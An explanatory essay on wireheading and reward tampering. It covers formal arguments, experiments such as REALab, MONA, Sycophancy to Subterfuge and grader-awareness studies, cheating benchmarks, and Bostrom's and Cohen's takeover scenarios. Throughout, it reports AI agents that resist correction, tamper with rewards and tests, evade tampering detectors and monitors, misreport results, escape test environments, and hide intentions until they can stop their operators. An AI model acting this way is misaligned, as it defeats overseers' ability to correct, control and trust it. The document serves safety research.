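The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks instead. If the agent steps on a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two more tiles let the agent flip the settings itself. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

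A current-reward-function agent has no reason to step on the settings tiles, but it may have a reason to avoid the user. If it accepts the user's correction, it will later collect diamonds, and may even push rocks back out of the goal area to make room. That future scores badly under its present reward function, which favours rocks. An agent that takes this into account walks around the user, much as Omohundro predicted when he argued that advanced systems would protect their goals. In the diagram, a chain runs from today's action, through tomorrow's reward function and tomorrow's action, to the states that today's function scores.

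Designers can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions, even though it may not. The agent then neither avoids the user nor seeks them out.

| Agent | Settings tiles | User's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both to +1 | Does not let it stand |
| Protects its present reward function | Leaves them alone | Walks around the user |
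| Ignores the prospect of change | Leaves them alone | Accepts it if its route passes the user |
| Tries to learn the intended reward function | Leaves them alone | Seeks it out, if it trusts the user |

Whether an agent protects its reward function or ignores possible changes to it determines how corrigible the agent is, meaning how readily it accepts correction. A protective agent guards against accidental changes, but it also stops designers from fixing their mistakes. An agent that ignores possible changes lets people correct it, but it does nothing to prevent accidental changes or prepare for a new goal. For example, it might push a diamond into a corner from which it can never retrieve it, and then be told to collect diamonds. Designers who are not sure they have written the right reward function have good reason to accept these drawbacks.

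An agent that tries to learn the intended reward function can prepare for several possible goals and has a reason to seek information from the user, but it may do so too forcefully, for instance by interrogating them. It also relies on its designers' assumptions about how people express what they want, and if these are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the user change the learning process itself and building the agent to ignore the possibility of such changes.

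Existing training methods may already favor one kind of agent or the other. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will follow its current best estimates from then on, so it may ignore future changes. Some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce the protective kind.

These results also assume that nobody else can see the agent's reward function. If others can read it, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

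### False inputs to a sound reward function

Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with a reward function's inputs as a separate problem, because a current-reward-function agent can still do it. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver show that the car has arrived, so the car stops driving. It gets full reward even though nobody has altered the reward function.

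In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward function uses only that view. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

A reward function with access to every past action and observation could in principle prevent this by rewarding only one exact route. In the grid, that route is to move one step up, then move right, then stop. But designers who know the route could program it directly instead of rewarding the agent for finding it.

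Hibbard's proposal to base reward on the agent's beliefs is more practical, because an agent that remembers taping a fake diamond to its lens need not believe the diamond is real. The proposal depends on the agent having made enough undistorted observations to form accurate beliefs, and on the reward function interpreting those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find a state of belief that the function wrongly counts as success.

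To stop the agent from tampering with its beliefs, designers can again have it score the future with its current predictive model. They face the same choice between an agent that protects its current model, and so may resist improvements to it, and one that ignores future changes to the model and has no reason to resist them.

Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent with both repairs has no incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs. This should remain true however capable the agent becomes, whereas a capable enough agent might defeat encryption or isolation of the reward function. But the argument is about the objective that designers write down, and it does not establish that a trained network will pursue that objective. Everitt and colleagues leave practical tests to later work.

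### Asking about one action while taking another

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated world in which trained agents can tamper with their own feedback. Most simulators deliver reward through a channel the agent cannot alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the reward, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings. The agent is supposed to gather small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a room with a large apple worth 10.

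Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* to test a design that separates the action an agent takes from the action a supervisor scores. The supervisor's score, called approval, takes an action's later consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next score. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other.

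Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. An agent that is scored on what it has just done gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time raises every score by 5 on average, whichever action it asked about. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, so training still favours working.

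In general, if $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest approval of the queried action $k$ and $c$ is the amount that tampering adds, the average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the change to the network that makes $k$ more likely. It averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and $c$ does not depend on $k$, so $c$ has no effect on the average update.

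Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the correct feedback by more than 10:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
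| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. The better decoupled agent had the same rate. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples.

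The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, firing in 98% of episodes. An agent trained with a penalty for detected tampering learned to avoid detection by shifting the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and people are easier to influence. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because a user with simple wants is easier to satisfy. Decoupling would not help much if the user came to approve specifically of suggesting games. The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount, and Uesato and colleagues accept that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Supervisors would also have to judge actions that the agent never took,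 which may be harder than judging ones they can see.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Much of the improvement in REALab came before decoupling. Agents that maximised only the next approval score tampered when they happened to pass a block, but they didn't go out of their way to reach one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made this short-sightedness the basis of a training method. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training adjusts each action using only

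$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. An action gets no credit for rewards from later steps. In the example where an agent needs five unrewarded steps to capture its signal, the first step would earn nothing unless the overseer approved of it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. One was a grid where the agent should push a single box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Agents that optimised over enough steps blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent did not.

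In another setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on good tests it had never seen.

In the last setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant more favourably than those of an identical English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

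The protection holds only if approval depends on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, rather than on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the hidden signals returned, because the summaries could still influence the copy's decision.

Even then, an overseer can foresee a good result without seeing how the agent will achieve it. Filan raised this objection with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, drawing on an earlier argument by Richard Ngo. An overseer might approve a company structure because it will clearly make money, and fail to notice that the money will come from something shady. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially if approval came from a prediction market whose traders spotted the profit, but he thought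 it unlikely if a person judged each step.

Filan also asked why the programming model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the language model grading the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. This suggests that although MONA removes the extra reward for setting up a later trick, the overseer may still need to prefer honest work slightly.

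MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answer to each test. It also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have learned move 37, which baffled experts when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still catch and correct reward hacking. MONA would not guarantee good behaviour in later systems either, since a model may seek reward because of something it learned outside this training.

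## Whether trained AI systems go after their own reward signal

AIXI and the other agents in the formal argument maximise reward because their designers defined them that way. Developers don't define a trained network's goal so directly. They write a reward function, use it to adjust the network's parameters, and then have to find out what the network does and why. The network might come to pursue reward as a goal, or it might only acquire habits that happened to earn reward during training.

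### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training would probably not produce a system that mainly wants reward. He started from what reward does to a network. In the simplest policy-gradient method, if an action $a$ in situation $s$ earns a reward $R$, training changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

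As before, the gradient term makes the action more likely, and the reward sets the size of the change. The network need not receive $R$ as an input or represent it. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network from outside, strengthening whatever computations led to the action.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainers press a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, so each press strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does and considers pressing it, it can predict that doing so would make it press the button more often. But like Omohundro's chess machine, it judges that future by its present preferences, which are about rubbish, so it has no reason to press the button. AIXI would press it because AIXI chooses actions by their predicted reward,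 but nothing makes the robot choose that way.

The argument still allows for wireheading that starts by accident. If the robot happened to press the button, training would make it more likely to press it again, much as trial and error led the Q-learning agent to settle on the corrupt tile. A robot that understood this could avoid trying the button.

If Turner is right, the shortcut is also an unreliable way to disarm a dangerous AI, since a system that doesn't care about reward might not take the shortcut.

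One reply is that a thought about reward can come just before a reward, and training would then strengthen that thought. Turner anticipated this reply and asked why anyone should expect that to happen more than they would expect a robot trained in a blue room to become preoccupied with blue walls.

There is a fairly good reason to expect a language model to think about its grader, the automated process that scores its output during training. The model has read about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about graders from the start. Thinking about the grader can also help it score well. Under the mechanism Turner describes, in which reward strengthens the thinking that led to it, training would then reinforce that kind of thinking.

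A simple case shows when this would happen. Suppose a model reasons about the grader with probability $p$ and only about the task the rest of the time, and that these two habits earn average rewards of $R_g$ and $R_t$. On average, a training step shifts the log-odds of reasoning about the grader in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(R_g - R_t)$$

If the grader rewards exactly what the designers intended, the two habits may earn the same reward, and training favours neither. If the grader has flaws, reasoning about it can earn more. The factor $p(1-p)$ supports Turner's side because it makes an initially rare habit spread slowly. A model that thinks about the grader once in a thousand attempts shifts about 250 times more slowly than one that does so half the time. So neither side can settle the matter without experiments.

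Those experiments measure different behaviours, though reports often call all of them reward hacking. A model whose code is graded by automated tests might exploit a flawed test by writing code that passes without working. It might aim at the grader, choosing what to write by working out what the grader will accept, even if the resulting code is good. Or it might alter the reward mechanism by editing the file that computes its score. Only the edit is clearly wireheading. Turner's argument is about what the system wants, and a model can learn to exploit a flawed test without wanting reward at all, just as the robot learned to bin rubbish.

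### Altering the reward mechanism

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a language model for reward tampering. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics or flattering the user's work. A later task let it earn reward by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, with access to a mock copy of the code that computed its reward.

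The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model not trained on the early tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

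These numbers are good evidence that the training caused the tampering, but weaker evidence about the model's goal. The model had already received reward for editing one record that its evaluation depended on, and it may have generalized that behavior to another. Turner's account would then explain the tampering as well as a desire for reward would.

Evidence of this kind remains scarce. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated reward hacking, including direct tampering, as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. Two studies agreed, but the rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions.

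Africa and Ting made tampering as easy as possible by letting two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own answers. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a control condition, it did not grade itself.

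The effect was largest on summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control group, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade counted and 0.55 when it did not, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the remainder may come from the accuracy measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and rarely scores even a good summary near 1. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade counted and close to zero or negative when it did not.

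Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so training may have left Mistral's existing arithmetic skill mostly intact. This explanation is simpler than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward to add together.

These models wireheaded by the usual definition, since each one set its own reward signal. They did not have to discover that they could set it, or understand that the grade was their reward. Any high grade earned a high reward, so training made high grades more likely. The experiment is a warning about training methods in which models grade their own work, but only weak evidence about such models' goals.

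Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. One environment offers a way to tamper. The agent should water tomato plants, but a bucket makes every plant look watered, which raises the observed reward without helping the tomatoes. Four models attempted it with no training on the task:

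| Model | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. But their prompts included only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, not the goal or the reward, so a model could have moved into the bucket without knowing what the bucket did.

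In the same study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an almost perfect but misleading score on a test of whether an agent avoids being switched off. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

### Aiming at the grader

A model that tries to score well with its grader usually behaves like one that tries to do what its developers want, because graders mostly reward what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as how much those beliefs affect the model's behavior.

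In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models respond to the preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If the copy that believes the grader prefers the first style uses it 80% of the time, and the copy that believes users prefer it uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

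Telling the model about the grader in a prompt would be much simpler, but capable models tend to notice. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Documents about a single party did not work either, because the models inferred one party's wishes from another's. One model, which Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Using documents that put two parties in direct conflict solved this problem. Højmark and colleagues then checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it identified the right party for each on short Python tasks.

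They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the checkpoints sided increasingly with the grader across 14 coding evaluations. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

The most striking result involves honesty. The model promises a supervisor that it will be honest, and then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences between honesty and finishing the task. The model broke its promise at these rates:

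| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents on task completion left its behaviour roughly unchanged. Most of the gap comes from the checkpoint becoming more honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

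This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Turner's claim. The late checkpoint internally represented the grader's preferences, and its choice to keep or break a promise depended on that representation, increasingly so as training went on. In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint deliberately disregarded the request. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

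The result is still far from wireheading, because a model can follow its grader's preferences without tampering with the grader. The method also does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. To find out what a committed reward-seeker would do, researchers have to create one, as Anthropic has done. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party.

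Reading a model's written reasoning would be an easier way to test for this, but it may miss much of it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads this activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was helping the model earn reward, as the reply to Turner requires.

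Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how a model learns about its evaluator. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with tests that it could exploit in three ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. Its pass rate on these tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on a complete set of tests not used in training peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

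Before the model cheated often, it became better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at identifying what the tests failed to check. On one sorting problem, the model sorted the list at step 20. At step 40, it returned the object that equals anything and apparently treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, the model wrote in its reasoning that this did not solve the problem, but it submitted the object anyway because the tests would accept it.

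When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the loopholes, the model turned to the others. When they switched to an accurate reward, it mostly stopped cheating but could still explain how to cheat, and it quickly resumed cheating once the flawed tests returned. They describe what it learned as a capability, which a model could also use to write code that satisfies both the tests and the user. Still, unlike Turner's robot, which learned nothing comparable about its button, the model learned a great deal about the evaluator from training on a flawed reward.

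Reinforcement learning may not turn every model into a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the work of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways for the result to show why the two models behaved differently.

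### Why some training runs might favour reward-seekers

The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. If 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced about 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help with every kind and be reinforced up to 10,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an essay that examines Turner's question using a mathematical toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough, however unlikely it is at the start. When its initial probability and the diversity of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

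Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to give such arguments better support. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

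Training in a variety of environments should favor a general strategy over a collection of narrow habits, but that strategy need not be reward-seeking. Doing what the user intended also works across environments, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader is accurate. For training to favor reward-seeking, the graders probably need flaws that a reward-seeker can exploit and an honest model cannot or will not.

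Training a model to exploit such flaws seems to make the grader influence its behaviour more. Højmark and colleagues measured this effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The original model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour toward what the grader favoured by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

### Exploiting flawed tests

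Researchers have caught models exploiting flawed tests far more often than altering a reward mechanism. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a text version of the boat race. After training, the models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile, and the two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 but an intended reward near zero. Before training, the models had done badly and shown no comparable gap between the two rewards.

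Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models never discovered that they could complete laps. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking did complete laps, and its observed reward was only 24. A model that explored more widely would have had little reason to change its behavior, so the reward function seems at least as much to blame.

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the source of news reports in early December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less than their competitors. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами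 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures compare companies, so on their own they do not show that models are improving over time. They also combine different kinds of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which was a bad way to do the task but not wireheading. A very low score suggests that the model rarely tampered with the scorer in these scenarios, but a high score could come entirely from other shortcuts.

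Tests of slightly older models gave intermediate rates. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that every model it checked tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models on hacking exercises with explicit rules, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 models that could skip checks or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. The three sets of tasks are too different for these numbers to show a trend.

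Cheating on a test is also an odd way to pursue reward, because the model isn't being trained and there is usually no reward to collect. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in is alarming either way, but researchers can't tell from it whether the agents were following habits from training or cared about the score itself.

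The blogger peralice (2026) made a better comparison over time in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by running successive Claude models on the same task, a trap with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When peralice told the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53% of runs, but Fable 5.2 cheated in only 7%.

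The newer model may have treated the added line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. But a model that aims at its grader would also cheat less if told that the grader checks for cheating. Low scores on cheating benchmarks are therefore weak evidence against reward-seeking, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, although the two models scored the same in Gray Swan's tests. In some of the runs where it cheated, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first mistook the reports of cheating for grader errors. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task.

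## What an agent does once it controls its reward

AISafety.info describes two things an AI that wants reward might do once it can hold its reward signal at the maximum. It might stop doing anything, which could be harmless, or, if it is powerful, it might act to keep people from interfering, which could be dangerous. Any plan to disable an over-capable agent by letting it wirehead depends on the agent becoming inactive.

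That prediction suits simple systems. Tomasik (2014) describes a light-seeking robot that stays pressed against a lightbulb forever. He expects learners of this kind to wirehead only by accident and then to "just get stuck". The robot can't work out that someone may turn off the light, so it does nothing to prevent that.

The argument that a more capable agent would stop acting is that once the signal reads 1 at every step, no action can raise it. But if every action leads to the same return, the agent is indifferent between resting and doing anything else, so its behaviour depends on how its code breaks ties. If the agent thinks there is even a tiny chance that someone will repair the sensor, the actions are no longer tied, because those that prevent the repair have a slightly higher expected return.

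### Infrastructure profusion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the second prediction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximise its discounted future reward. The AI seizes its own reward circuit and clamps the signal at full strength. Its only goal would be that signal, so it would take control of all available resources to serve it. Danaher compares it to a junkie who puts great time and ingenuity into getting a fix. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for a goal that looked modest.

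An agent that controls its reward needs hardly any resources to store a high number in memory, so it would use most of its resources to protect that number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the AI's computer needs electricity and replacement parts, and that securing these could mean controlling much of the economy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also calls it plausible that stable wireheading would require control of all existing infrastructure.

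An AI that reasoned this way might not touch its reward signal at first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and knows its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI whose operators could still switch it off would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to stop them. The prospect of tampering later would give it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. Its operators would see an obedient system, and a trap triggered by tampering might catch nothing until they could no longer stop the AI.

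*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, quotes Steven Pinker's objection that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Pinker is right that being smart is not the same as wanting something, but Bostrom's AI doesn't need a wish to dominate anyone. Its goal is high future reward, and it has a reason to stop people because they are able to lower that reward. How much effort it would put into stopping them depends on how heavily it weights later reward.

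### What protection is worth

Consider an agent that has captured its signal and receives a reward of 1 at every step. After each step there is a chance $h$ that someone switches it off, and then it receives nothing more. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, its expected return is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $h$ is 1%, the expected return is about 50. With no risk it would be 100. Now suppose the agent can remove the risk permanently by working for $n$ steps without reward, during which someone may still switch it off. This is worthwhile if

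$$\big(\gamma(1-h)\big)^n\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;>\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With these numbers, the agent should be willing to go up to 34 steps without reward to be safe from the 1% risk. At a discount factor of 0.999, the limit is 216 steps. At 0.5, the expected return is 1.98 with the risk and 2 without it, but giving up even one step's reward would reduce it to 0.99, so the agent should accept the risk. Giving up one step's reward is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.91.

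A low discount factor therefore looks like a good safeguard, but the calculation assumes that the agent gives up reward while it works on protection. If it has already fixed its signal at 1, it receives 1 whatever it does, and it can guard the signal while still collecting. Its gain from removing the risk immediately is

$$\frac{\gamma h}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-h)\big)}$$

This gain is about 50 when the discount factor is 0.99 and about 0.02 when it is 0.5. A maximiser with nothing else to gain will take even the smaller one.

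When an agent should stop protecting itself also depends on how much reward it gives up to do so. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that must give up reward to protect itself should stop once the risk falls below about one in 10,000 per step, because another step without reward would lose more than it saved. An agent that can protect itself without giving up reward never reaches such a point. Designers could subtract a small penalty from the reward for every action, but an agent that controls its reward signal may be able to cancel the penalty.

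### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning its goal from reward can never tell whether the goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal reports. Cohen explained their main example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. As with AIXI and the chess sensor, the agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward depends on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on what the camera sees.

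A capable agent would have reason to test which hypothesis is right, and it could do so by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, so the agent would drop the first hypothesis. From then on, its best plan would be to control what the camera sees and prevent any interference.

One of the hosts suggested that the agent could do this on a small scale, by sealing off its surroundings and showing pieces of paper to the camera. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" An agent that could even slightly raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years, for example by building a comet defence, would do so. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy in which the agent would leave people none for growing food.

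The argument has six assumptions. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each one is to fail for various shares of the very advanced agents that people might build without trying to avoid the problem. He deliberately made the estimates optimistic:

| Assumption | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | 10% chance that this fails for at least 5% of agents |
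| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | 40% chance for at least 40% |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal | 25% chance for at least 35% |
| 4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | 30% chance for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | 15% chance for at least 10% |
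| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win | 5% chance for at least 1% |

These are Cohen's guesses, written for a prize competition, but they show where he thinks the argument is weakest. He has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It is pessimistic, so it expects little from an untested act such as tampering and does not try it. Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's surroundings. An agent that has only seen chessboards would find "I get reward for winning" much simpler than a theory involving the planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess, and it might never consider the second theory. Cohen expects this protection to disappear in agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need to understand computers and cameras anyway. The fourth assumption becomes doubtful if the agent cares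 only about the next few rewards, because an experiment then uses up much of the time that matters to it.

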